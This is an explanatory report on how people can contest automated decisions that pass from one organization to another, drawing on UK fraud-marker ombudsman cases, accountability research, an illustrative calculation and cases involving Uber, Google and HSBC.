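# Contesting automated decisions that pass between organizations

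## What is a decision chain, and what does contesting one require?

Companies and public bodies often act against people because of an automated output from another, independent organization. This sequence is a decision chain. For example, a bank closes an account because a fraud-screening company's software marks the customer as risky, or a benefits office stops a payment because a tax agency's records disagree with its own. Rights of appeal are usually designed for a single decision-maker who knows the reasons for a decision and can reverse it. In a decision chain, one organization may know the reasons while another can reverse the decision.

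Suppose Ruth has accounts at three banks that all buy a service from the same fraud-screening firm. The firm's software wrongly matches Ruth with another woman of the same name who has a record of fraud, and reports Ruth to the banks as a likely fraudster. Within a week, each bank closes her account because of the firm's mistake.

The screening firm is the source, the organization whose system produces the output. Its report about Ruth is the flag, which is any output about a person that passes from a source to an enforcer, an organization that acts on it. The three banks are the enforcers. Ruth suffers a lockout, which can also be the loss of a service, a payment, a licence or a legal status. If the screening team were a department of the bank, a manager with authority over both could order a correction. But the firm and the banks are independent organizations connected only by contracts,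 and Ruth is not a party to them.

### Five kinds of link

Flags reach enforcers in at least five ways. Small changes to Ruth's case illustrate each of them.

| Link | What reaches the enforcer | Ruth's case, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number or grade, for which the enforcer chooses a cut-off | The firm rates Ruth 87 out of 100 for risk; one bank closes accounts above 80, another above 90 |
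| Shared list | An entry in a database of flagged people or content that several organizations consult | One bank's system enters Ruth's name, and the other two banks find it there |
| Database match | A report that two sets of records agree or conflict | The firm reports that Ruth's name matches a name in a fraud register |
| Referral | A named case, sent on for investigation or action | The firm sends each bank a file on Ruth and asks it to look into her |
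| Component service | An answer that the enforcer's own software requests and uses at once | A bank's login page calls the firm's identity check, which rejects Ruth |

These differences affect what a person can dispute. With a score, Ruth could dispute either the score of 87 or the cut-off of 80, but she would have to go to a different organization for each. An entry on a shared list can outlast the events that prompted it, and organizations that have never dealt with the one that added it may act on it. A database match can be false even when every record in both databases is accurate, as when two women share a name. A referral leaves the decision to the enforcer, at least formally.

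Component services are probably the hardest links to notice from outside. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-monitoring software that universities buy and that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. A student whom the software rejects sees the university and perhaps the software's brand, but has little reason to think of Amazon. Links can also combine, as in another of the paper's examples, where one service detects a face in a video stream, a separate service identifies the person, and a third system records their presence and raises an alert.

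### Contestation, explanation and recourse

Suppose Ruth complains and her bank wants to help. She needs contestation, the chance to challenge the decision as wrong to someone who can change it. An explanation or recourse would not give her that chance. The bank could explain that her details resembled those of a known fraudster. It could also offer recourse, which in research on automated decisions means advice on changing one's own circumstances to get a better result next time, such as building up a longer account history.

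Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, put the contrast in terms of starting assumptions. Recourse takes the decision as valid, whereas contestation presumes that it may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse looks forward and supposes cooperation, while contestation looks back at a past decision and sets the person against an institution that may prefer its errors to stay hidden. (The word has other uses. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, apply "recourse" to any action that halts a harm, whoever takes it.)

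Freiesleben and colleagues also formalize contestation, which helps to locate an error. Let *y* be the fact the decision-maker cares about, here 1 if Ruth is a fraudster and 0 if not. Nobody can observe *y* directly, so the decision-maker looks at features *x*, such as her payment history, and acts if the probability of fraud given those features, *p(x)*, exceeds a threshold *τ*. In practice the decision-maker has only an estimated model *p̂* and the recorded data *x̃*, so it acts when *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*. A person can contest the result at two levels. She can show that it conflicts with the fact *y*, or that it conflicts with what her true features warrant, because the model or the data is wrong.

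They find three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker who takes its own standards seriously to reconsider. The simplest is evidence that the data was wrong. If Ruth proves that the fraud record belongs to someone else, and a sound model would clear her on the correct data, the decision should be overturned. The second is evidence that the model never considered, such as the dated drafts a student uses to answer an accusation of cheating. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the developer retrained the model ten times with different but equally defensible choices, and seven versions flagged a customer while three cleared her. The estimated chance that the model in use is wrong about her would be at least 0.3, the smaller of the two shares. That calculation assumes accurate data, so it would not help Ruth.

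Standard explanation methods do less than people often hope. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the result ("with two fewer transfers you would have passed"). Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when such an explanation conflicts with correct human intuitions, it shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the person's data. The model may still be right about that person. Huang and Grote reach a similar view in a different way, and call counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding data errors. Decision chains make explanation harder still. In a case study in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a downstream developer cannot probe the upstream models and has to build its explanation from the suppliers' explanations, which makes it less accurate.

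Both philosophical accounts concern a single decision-maker, which limits how far they apply to decisions that pass between organizations. When a bank buys a score from a firm, the threshold *τ* belongs to the bank, but the model *p̂* and the data *x̃* belong to the firm. To contest a decision successfully because the data are wrong, Ruth needs somebody to rerun the model with the right data, and her bank cannot do that. Huang and Grote set aside even the milder case in which a human official weighs a model's recommendation, because the person contesting the decision would then also have to understand the official's reasoning. A second organization seems likely to add at least that much difficulty.

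### What a working appeal needs

Courts worked out much of what a fair appeal contains long before software made decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New York City welfare recipients, the US Supreme Court required a hearing before payments stopped. According to Justia's summary, recipients had to get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to confront adverse witnesses and present their own arguments and evidence to the decision-maker. Judge Henry Friendly's 1975 list of such protections remains influential. According to Ballotpedia's *Learning Journey*, it includes an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, and the right to present evidence. These rules bind government. A private bank owes Ruth similar protections only if a statute or contract requires them, but the list is still useful for judging any appeal. Adapted to decision chains,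 it becomes five requirements: notice, evidence, a forum, a standard and a remedy.

Notice must arrive in time, give the reason for the action and name the source. If the bank writes only that it has closed the account, Ruth won't know that a screening firm was involved. Evidence means that she can see the material against her, here the other woman's record, and answer it with her own.

The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify what it did, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) restates his account and draws four questions from it: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Ruth's bank can answer all four about the closure, but none with confidence about the mistaken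 match. A complaints desk that can only look up the same flag again is not a forum in this sense.

The standard determines what question the forum decides and how much proof it requires. A review on the merits examines whether the flag was correct. A narrower review examines only whether staff followed procedure, and all three banks might well pass it, since they received a flag and their terms allowed them to close accounts. Huang and Grote distinguish between enough evidence to trigger a review and enough to overturn the decision. Ruth's passport may well be enough to trigger a review, but she probably also needs the firm's record to get the decision overturned.

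The remedy has to undo the lockout and correct the flag. If one bank only reopens Ruth's account, her other two accounts stay closed, and a fourth bank that subscribes next month will receive the same report. She needs propagation of corrections, which means sending the correction to every organization that received the wrong flag. She may also need interim relief, the suspension or softening of a sanction while an appeal is pending, because her rent will fall due before anyone finishes a review. The hearing in *Goldberg* gave people similar protection because it came before the payments stopped. A bare right to contest, such as the one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, does little for her if any of these parts is missing.

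### Many hands and the accountability horizon

Ruth's case raises the question of who should answer to her. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a research workshop, raises the same question for AI systems in general, asking what and whom a person is contesting and who has the responsibility to respond. Thompson described a similar difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980, online 2014) and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected both blaming whoever sits at the top and blaming everyone together, and proposed judging each person by what they caused and what they willed. Applied to organizations, that test gives an awkward result in Ruth's case, because the firm that caused the error did not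 choose the closure, and each bank chose it without knowing of the error.

Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, extended the problem to software. According to Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum saw it operate at four levels: no one person in a company makes all the development decisions; separate groups write separate modules; one system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable; and a fault may lie in the hardware, in the code or where the two meet. Decision chains are closest to the third level, dependence between systems, except that a separate organization runs each system.

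Cobbe and colleagues argue that much of the earlier research treated an algorithmic system as the product of one organization, however many people worked there. But software developers now assemble products from services that other companies host and control. The result is an algorithmic supply chain, in which several actors' systems exchange data and together produce an outcome. Often no single actor controls the whole chain, and the participants may not know of one another.

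Several features of such chains affect Ruth's position. Whoever builds on a faulty service inherits its faults and may notice only when something odd happens. A supplier with thousands of customers doesn't depend much on any one of them, so a small bank has little leverage to make it re-examine one flag. Suppliers also use their service agreements to disclaim legal responsibility for the results of using their products. The data can take a different path each time, so the full chain may become apparent only after it has produced its result. If nobody kept a record at the time, there may be no way to reconstruct the chain for an appeal.

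The paper's best-known idea is the accountability horizon, the point beyond which an actor cannot see the rest of the chain. An organization generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but often nothing further. Ruth's bank knows the screening firm and may know that the firm buys fraud records, but it probably doesn't know who compiled them. The firm knows which banks subscribe but not necessarily what they do with a flag. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three reasons why the final user of a system may be unaware of risks that arose upstream: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realize that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the combination of parts rather than any one of them. The third can happen without any particular party making an error. For example,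 the firm might intend its flag as a prompt for extra checks, and a bank might treat it as a reason to close the account.

The paper by Cobbe and colleagues is a conceptual analysis, mainly of how AI services are made and run, and it does not measure how far along a chain organizations can see. Its analysis applies very well to component services and fairly well to scores. It fits shared lists and referrals less closely, because the second organization receives a finding about a person and may use no AI of its own. Newer empirical work fills only part of the gap. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships among about 9,700 organizations from more than 13,000 public documents. But their search began from 36 developers of large AI models, and public documents leave out private deals, so the map would miss links such as a bank's contract with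 a screening firm.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analyzed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found in both that accountability was diffused between organizations. They conclude that every organizational boundary gives the actors an opportunity to pass the blame. One engineer they interviewed compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier. The interviews record how professionals think about accountability, not how often a person like Ruth gets sent from one company to another.

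Researchers disagree about whether the problem can be solved. Nguyen and colleagues hold that some arrangements of actors, systems and institutions make accountability impossible until the arrangement itself changes. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about harms that originate in reused models, and regard tracing them as a solvable technical challenge. The hopeful view looks closer to the truth in a case like Ruth's, because the firm and the banks are identifiable companies that a court or regulator can reach, and the firm could look up which banks received its flag. Whether anyone has a duty to make it do so depends on the law and on the contracts between the firm and the banks.

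## Where does an appeal fail when two organizations are involved?

Ruth's appeal starts when her first bank writes that it has reviewed her account and will close it in 60 days. Her story is invented, but most of what follows has a real counterpart in complaint records from the United Kingdom. British companies share fraud records through Cifas, a not-for-profit membership body that manages the country's largest database of fraud risk, according to its *Information for Consumers*. A member that believes it has found fraud files an entry, commonly called a marker, which other members see when they search. The member that files the marker is the source, and a member that acts on it is an enforcer. Customers who object can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts. Its decisions record how each side justified itself, though a handful of them can't show how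 often appeals fail.

### Finding the source

Ruth's letter contains no reason for the decision or reference to the screening firm. The nearest real case is *DRN-4938196*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision from early 2025. A customer, Mr O, applied to TSB Bank for a savings account in 2023. TSB found that two other businesses had filed Cifas markers against him. It refused the application and also closed his current account, without telling him why. The ombudsman held that TSB did not have to describe the Cifas record to him, since he could get it from Cifas.

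Mr O did get it, but only a customer who has heard of Cifas would know to ask. Cifas tells consumers that an organization should explain a refusal and name any fraud prevention services it used. It also says that most of its members use at least one other agency, so a clean record at Cifas doesn't rule out a flag elsewhere.

People can go for years without knowing that a company has filed a marker against them. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3619227* (2022), Ms I applied to Halifax for a credit card and only then learned of a marker it had filed five years earlier. In the same service's *DRN-5680178* (2025), Mr W's main bank account was suddenly closed, and he then discovered a four-year-old marker from Virgin Money, where he said he had never opened an account.

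A claim can also fail because the evidence refers to the wrong fraud marker. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5629077* (2025), Lloyds Bank admitted that it had wrongly filed a fraud marker against Mr I, who said he had lost a job offer because of the marker. But the email he produced as proof referred to a Cifas marker, and Lloyds had filed a different type, so the ombudsman declined to hold Lloyds responsible for the lost job.

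### Each organization points to the other

Suppose Ruth learns the firm's name anyway and takes her passport to the bank. The complaints handler can see the flag but not the record behind it. TSB was in much the same position and the ombudsman did not expect it to do more. TSB could act solely on the marker, she held, and "didn't have to conduct its own investigation" into whether it was correct. (Enforcers do have some choice here. Mr O said that another of his banks had listened to him and offered to reopen his account.)

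This seems to conflict with what Cifas tells consumers, that a member "must not simply reject an application or close a facility" when a search returns a record, but the two positions may be compatible. The further investigation that Cifas describes is meant to confirm that the personal details on an application are correct, and a member could do that without asking whether the fraud happened. A careful check would probably help Ruth, whose only problem is that she shares a name with someone else. It would do little for a victim of identity theft, which Mr O said he was, because the thief would have used the victim's real details.

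Ruth then writes to the screening firm, which replies that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. Ms I's complaint against Halifax had a similar result. The ombudsman thought it unfair to hold Halifax responsible for other lenders' refusals, because those lenders should make their own enquiries and not refuse people just because of a marker. If Ms I was unhappy with those lenders, she would have to complain to them directly.

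Different ombudsmen decided these two cases, about two and a half years apart and on different facts, but a customer who received both answers would have nowhere left to appeal. The enforcer need not ask whether the marker is right, and the source need not answer for what the enforcer did with it. Each answer is reasonable enough for one organization taken alone, but the Financial Ombudsman Service deals with complaints against two banks separately, as it did with Mr O's. It also cannot hear complaints against fraud prevention agencies, only against the financial businesses that passed them information, according to its guidance for businesses, *Fraud markers*.

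*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a paper on hiring software, argues that existing rules create accountability gaps by assigning liability as if employers controlled the whole system, when several vendors may have supplied its parts.

### The clock runs

If Ruth's flag had been a Cifas marker, she would have had to follow the steps in Cifas' *Disputing information held about you* in order. After obtaining her record, she would complain to the organization that filed the marker, which can take up to eight weeks to give a final response. Cifas will conduct its own review only after that, and it aims to finish within a month. She could then go to the ombudsman or the relevant industry's complaints scheme. The complaint and the Cifas review alone could take about twelve weeks, and her 60 days' notice would have run out by then.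 Cifas lists no step that suspends the marker in the meantime.

The Financial Ombudsman Service gives financial businesses a shorter timetable for complaints about fraud and scams, with a final response due within 15 working days, or within 35 days if they are still investigating. A faster response would help, but a notice period before closure is of little use if the customer can't use the account. TSB blocked Mr O's account throughout the notice period, and he said he had to borrow cash and run up credit card debt. Lloyds also kept Mr I's accounts blocked. In a decision more than a year after the block, the ombudsman called this akin to immediate closure.

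Cifas says most disputes end at the first stage, with the organization that filed the marker, but it doesn't say how many of those customers succeeded. When Cifas reviews a dispute itself, it checks whether that organization followed the right procedures. That may give Ruth much less than a review of the merits of her case.

### A suspicion becomes a finding

Under Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*, a member may file a marker without proving fraud if it has clear, relevant and rigorous evidence that gives it reasonable grounds to believe someone committed or attempted fraud. With some exceptions, the member must also have already refused or ended a product because of the fraud.

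The ombudsmen have described the standard for recording a marker in different ways. In Ms I's case against a source, it was "reasonable suspicion of fraud", while in Mr W's case, also against a source, it was more than a suspicion. But in Mr O's case against an enforcer, the ombudsman wrote that businesses must record "matters of fact" on Cifas, and that TSB could act on the marker for that reason. So a source's belief on reasonable grounds had become a fact by the time it reached the enforcer, although nobody had gathered more evidence in between. The source may also not have asked for the person's own account. The ombudsman found no evidence that Virgin Money had ever asked Mr W about the money in the account, though she thought his answer would have made no difference, because other banks had reported that scam victims had paid into it.

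Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, produced a comparable effect in a simulation. Six AI agents, each representing a different company, handled the steps of a supply chain and filed reports. A separate AI auditor then had to decide whether and where a defect had entered. In almost 8,000 defect-free runs where no agent raised an alarm, the auditor accused nobody. But when an agent raised a false alarm in a defect-free run, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time with one model running the chain and 62.6% with another.

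The auditor was also poor at finding an origin that the agents had missed. With one of the two models, where no agent had suspected the true origin of a defect, the auditor found it in only 4.1% of runs using the agents' reports, compared with 60.3% using the underlying documents. Arslan then deleted the clause naming the suspected step from the reports and left the observations in place. Accuracy in those runs rose to 45.2%, but where the agents had suspected the right step, it fell from 70.5% to 55.7%.

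The percentages come from language models in a simulation and don't carry over to bank staff, though the trade-off probably does. A source's conclusion is useful when the source is usually right, but a reviewer who sees little else will tend to repeat the source's mistakes, and Ruth's bank has only the conclusion.

### Winning without being cleared

Suppose the firm finally accepts that it confused two women and tells the bank that forwarded the complaint, but not the other two banks. Mr O had a similar problem at the source. After he contacted Cifas, one of his two markers was replaced by an entry recording him as a victim of identity theft, but the other stayed, and TSB relied on it. Lloyds made its marker invisible to other institutions after about seven weeks and paid Mr I £1,100. Mr I said that other institutions had also closed his accounts and that he still had trouble opening new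 ones. Withdrawing a marker stops new enforcers from seeing it, but doesn't by itself reverse what earlier ones did.

Public bodies have the same difficulty. In *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection*, van Eck (2019) studied how two Dutch agencies, one for child benefit and one for tax, make automated decisions that other agencies rely on. If the first agency refuses a parent child benefit, the parent's application to a second agency for a related allowance also fails. A court can later quash the refusal, and the law then treats it as never having existed. The first agency can easily pay the benefit, but van Eck found that other agencies may avoid revising their own decisions because they fear unforeseen consequences in their IT systems. No one regarded those later effects as the first agency's responsibility. The fieldwork covered only two processes, but both are large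 and routine.

Even a complete correction may not last. Suppose the firm separates the two women's records by hand. Next month new fraud data arrives, and the software compares names again and makes the same match. Unless the firm has stored the correction where new data won't overwrite it, Ruth will be listed as a fraudster again, and she may find out only when another bank writes to her.

### Stewart's five failures

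In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes five types of failure in challenges to algorithmic decisions. They fit Ruth's appeal fairly well.

| Type of failure | Stewart's example | Ruth's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | An organization rejects an application and gives no reason | The bank's letter leaves out the firm and its flag |
| Explanation without evidence | An applicant hears "insufficient credit history" but cannot check the assessment | The bank mentions a fraud record, which only the firm can show her |
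| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes content and has no appeal route | She has the record, but the bank won't judge it and the firm says it closed nothing |
| Forum without standards | Reviewers have unlimited discretion | The bank agrees to look again but has no test for a wrong flag |
| Standards without remedies | A bureau admits an error but doesn't update the record | The firm admits the mistake and two banks keep the old flag |

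Stewart arranges the five stages as a pipeline in which each requires the one before. That works for a single organization. In a decision chain, Ruth may find her forum at the bank and her evidence at the firm, so she may pass every stage without passing them all at the same organization.

To see how much evidence matters, Stewart coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as employment, housing, policing and benefits. Claimants who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%). Those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%), when California reversed mass lockouts of benefit claimants after public outcry and pressure from legislators. Explanations seemed to make no difference. In four cases the claimants received detailed explanations but no evidence, and they lost all four.

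The gap does not show that giving Ruth the record would raise her chances from 9% to 93%. Stewart says it should not be read as causal and lists five selection effects. Lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never reach a court. Claimants who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop out before a ruling. Defendants who face damaging disclosures often settle, whatever the merits. Experienced lawyers choose strong cases, and judges may order disclosure more readily in cases they already favor. The strength of a case may also explain both why a claimant gets the evidence and why they win. Stewart thinks the first effect makes the gap look smaller than it is, but most of the others could easily make it look larger.

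The coding raises further doubts. One researcher did all of it, and no independent person checked the results, though a second pass over 50 cases two weeks later gave nearly the same ones. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. The measure of access therefore partly reflects the strength of the case. The totals also vary slightly between tables, and three losing cases that had evidence according to the text are listed in the appendix as having none. Correcting these problems is unlikely to close so wide a gap, but the 9% is based on very few cases. The percentages leave out 48 cases that are still running, including 17 of the 28 without access.

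In at least two of the cases lost without evidence, both against Uber, the claimants lost because courts enforced arbitration agreements. The obstacle was the forum, and better evidence might not have changed the outcome. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access to the evidence and still lost, which Stewart attributes to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Stewart therefore describes two gates, one for getting evidence and one for having a claim that the law recognizes. In decision chains, an enforcer's contract terms can close the second gate. TSB's terms allowed it to act on suspected fraud, so proof that the remaining marker was wrong might not have won Mr O his case against TSB, though it would have mattered far more against the business that filed the marker.

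The survey defines success as a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of $50,000 or more. Any of these can leave an individual's record unchanged, so a success by this definition might not give Ruth what she needs. The survey is good support for the modest claim that people rarely win without evidence, but weaker support for Stewart's proposed remedy, a right to test the system with altered inputs.

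### What the failures add up to

Failures in sequence multiply. The following numbers are all invented, but they give a sense of how quickly people drop out.

Suppose the firm screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fraudsters. It flags 900 of the fraudsters (90%) and 1,998 of the other 999,000 people (0.2%). About 69% of the people flagged have done nothing wrong, so a bank that treats the flag as a finding of fraud will usually be wrong.

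Now follow the 1,998. Half of them learn who the source is, which leaves 999. Of those, 60% find a forum with the power to change the decision, leaving about 599, and 70% of these win, leaving about 420. Each winner has three banks, and the correction has an independent chance of 0.8 of reaching each one. The chance that it reaches all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The share of wrongly flagged people who are cleared everywhere is therefore

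0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.108

or about 11%, some 215 people. Nearly half of those who won their appeals still have a flag at one or more banks.

The term that matters most depends on what kind of improvement is possible. The table shows how many people are cleared everywhere when one term improves and the others stay the same.

| Term | Starting value | Cleared if it rises by 0.1 | Cleared if it reaches 1 |
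|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the source | 0.5 | 258 | 430 |
| Finding a forum with power | 0.6 | 251 | 358 |
| Winning there | 0.7 | 246 | 307 |
| Correction reaching each bank | 0.8 | 306 | 420 |

A small improvement would clearly help most in the propagation of corrections, because that probability is multiplied three times, once for each bank. If one step could be made perfect, telling people the source would help slightly more than propagation with three banks, but not with four or more. With ten banks, only about 45 people would be cleared everywhere, even if each bank still received 80% of the corrections. Improving the chance of winning the appeal, which probably gets the most attention, would help least whether the improvement was small or complete.

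The figure of 0.512 assumes that the banks are independent. If all three read the same live list, one correction reaches all of them or none, so the share of winners cleared at all three rises to 0.8, or about 336 people. If each bank instead fails a different fifth of the winners, only 40% are cleared at all three, or about 168 people. The average is 80% per bank in both cases, so a regulator who checked the banks one at a time could not tell them apart. The example also leaves out correlated errors, in which several sources wrongly flag the same person.

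The other terms may also change. People who discover the source today are probably more persistent than average, or have better help. If every letter named the source, many of the newcomers might be worse at finding a forum or arguing a case, so the number cleared would rise, but to less than 430. The calculation also leaves out errors that return later. If a data refresh restored the error for 1% of the cleared people each month, about 190 of the original 215 would still be clear after a year.

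## What happened to people locked out on another company's flag?

Court cases, settlements and press investigations document four chains of decisions between organizations outside the Cifas system, involving Uber drivers in London, a father with a Google account, a mosque that banked with HSBC, and shoppers in British stores. In the first three, a favorable finding from one organization or court did not by itself undo what another organization had done.

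| Person | Source | Enforcer | Where they appealed | How long it took | What they got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London driver, 2021 | Uber, using Microsoft software | Transport for London | Magistrates' court | Unclear | Licence and legal costs |
| Pa Edrissa Manjang, courier | Microsoft software | Uber Eats | Employment tribunal | About two years and five months from claim to settlement | Account and an undisclosed sum |
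| "Mark", father | Google | Google and the police | Google, twice | First refusal within days; news of police clearance after ten months | Nothing from Google |
| Finsbury Park Mosque | World-Check | HSBC | High Court, against World-Check's owner | Two and a half years from closure to settlement | Corrected profile, £10,000 and costs |
| Byron Long, shopper | Facewatch's shared list | B&M | The shop, then the data regulator | Unclear | Apology and the offer of a £25 voucher |

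### Uber, Microsoft and Transport for London

Transport for London (TfL) licenses the city's private hire drivers and the companies they work for. In November 2019 it found Uber unfit to hold a licence, because unauthorized drivers had uploaded their photos to other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber began using a face check in April 2020 and regained its licence that September, according to Computer Weekly's *TfL under fire for relying on Uber facial-verification data in licensing decisions* (2021). Drivers take a selfie when they log in, and Microsoft's Face API software compares it with a photo in Uber's database.

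A failed check could pass through three organizations. Microsoft's software reported a mismatch, Uber deactivated the driver, and London's rules obliged Uber to tell TfL, which then decided whether the driver could keep a licence. Losing the licence probably did the most damage, because a driver without one can't work for Uber's competitors either.

TfL would normally write to a driver about an adverse report and give them a chance to respond. Drivers can usually keep working while they appeal, said James Farrar, general secretary of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), but not in cases of alleged fraud. TfL then revoked the licence at once. The driver could go to a magistrates' court but couldn't work in the meantime. (Uber had kept operating while it appealed against TfL's decision about its own licence.)

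In a case that ended on July 5, 2021, a driver was delivering food for Uber Eats when the check failed. Uber also closed his private hire account, and TfL revoked his licence. The City of London Magistrates' Court ordered TfL to reinstate the licence and pay his legal costs, which Farrar called extraordinary for a licensing authority. According to the driver's solicitor's notes of the judgment, the court found that TfL had relied solely on Uber's evidence and called the decision "perverse and unreasonable". TfL told Computer Weekly that it revokes licences immediately in cases of identity fraud to keep passengers safe. That might justify revoking a licence before investigating, but Farrar said TfL asked Uber to substantiate the allegation only when the driver challenged the decision.

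The magistrates expected more of TfL than the ombudsman had expected of TSB, which could act on a fraud marker without investigating it. TfL is a public authority, which probably explains much of the difference.

Face matching played no part in the case of another driver, Abdifatah Abdalla. Uber accused him of sharing his account after its app detected two attempts to sign in from different places. TfL revoked his licence a month later, so he couldn't drive for Kapten or Bolt. In April 2021 the same magistrates' court ordered TfL to give it back, finding that "no investigation has taken place". Drivers who had won a default judgment against Uber in Amsterdam that month still had to appeal to the magistrates individually, because the Dutch order covered only their Uber accounts.

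There was some reason to doubt Uber's reports. In a March 2021 letter to London's mayor, the union and two campaign groups said TfL's own evidence showed only 21 of 90,000 drivers sharing access to the app. When fraud is that rare, even a fairly accurate check can fail more honest drivers than dishonest ones, much as the screening firm in Ruth's story flagged more innocent people than fraudsters. Uber said that at least two people review each case before it removes a driver, which should catch some mistakes.

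Microsoft didn't accept responsibility either. It told the ADCU that errors in Uber's human review were not grounds for ending Uber's licence to use the software. Microsoft's president had said in 2019 that the technology worked less well for women and people of color.

Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier in Oxfordshire, in 2021 after repeated facial recognition mismatches, and he brought a race discrimination claim to a tribunal that October. Uber Eats tried to have the claim struck out (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*). The judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed the refusal in September 2023. The parties settled in March 2024, eight months before the final hearing, so the tribunal never decided whether the software was biased (BCLP, 2024, *UK HR Two Minute Monthly*).

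Manjang got his account back, but he had help that most couriers lack. The union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, funded his case, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The commission's chair told the BBC, in *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, that nobody had made Manjang aware that Uber Eats was deactivating his account or given him a clear way to challenge the technology.

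### Google and the San Francisco police

Google closed Mark's account because of its own flag, so only the police investigation resulted from a decision chain. The case shows what happens when the second organization in a chain disagrees with the first. The main source is The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), which gives only his first name.

In February 2021 Mark's toddler had a painful genital infection, and a nurse asked the family to send photos before a video appointment. Mark's phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where an AI tool flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. A Google moderator would then have looked at them. Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" and gave him a link to a list of possible reasons. He explained the infection on an appeal form, but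 Google rejected the appeal a few days later without further explanation.

Federal law also required Google to report the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that passes such reports to the police. Within a week of the photos, the San Francisco police were seeking Mark's searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address were both through Google and had stopped working when he lost his account. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021, ten months after it began.

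Mark asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent. By Mark's account, the investigator replied that Mark would have to talk to Google and said, "There's nothing I can do." Mark appealed to Google again with the police report and lost again. He considered suing but decided it probably wasn't worth $7,000. Cassio, a father in Houston, had almost the same experience. A detective quickly cleared him after seeing his messages to the pediatrician, but Google kept his account closed.

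Google stood by both decisions. A company can reasonably ban more than the criminal law does. The Times reporter, who saw Mark's photos, thought the decision to flag them was understandable. Google's head of child safety said reviewers had seen no rash or redness. They had also found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it, but thought it was probably a family moment he had filmed one morning. He couldn't say so in his first appeal because he didn't know Google had flagged a video.

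Neither father recovered his account, though one got back some of the data that Google had given the police, the reporter later told Pixel Envy for *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*. According to Hill's *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), a mother in Colorado lost her account after her nine-year-old used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. She got it back after four months, once the Times had raised her case with Google.

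Google now reviews appeals in such cases up to twice, and people can add information the second time. That would help someone with a doctor's letter or a police report if the reviewer gives it weight, but Google does not promise to follow a police finding.

### World-Check and Finsbury Park Mosque

One company flagged Finsbury Park Mosque in London and another, HSBC, acted on the flag, but neither told the mosque about it. On July 22, 2014, HSBC wrote to the mosque that it now fell outside the bank's "risk appetite", giving no further explanation and no right of appeal. For their BBC investigation *Why did HSBC shut down bank accounts?*, Meisel and Oborne (2015) gained access to World-Check, a database of risk profiles that 49 of the world's 50 largest banks used. It listed the mosque under "terrorism".

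World-Check's profile dealt at length with the years when Abu Hamza, a cleric with proven links to terrorism, had controlled the mosque. World-Check also noted that a new committee had taken over about a decade before, with the tacit approval of the police, but only a careful reader would have found this. A bank employee who looked mainly at the profile's category would have got the wrong idea about the mosque.

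World-Check's owner, Thomson Reuters, said in its disclaimers that users should verify the information with the subject of a profile before acting, and that the decision about an account lay with the bank. HSBC doesn't seem to have checked with the mosque, whose chairman was astonished by the letter. The bank refused to discuss the closures with the BBC, except to say that it considers many factors and can't always give customers specific reasons.

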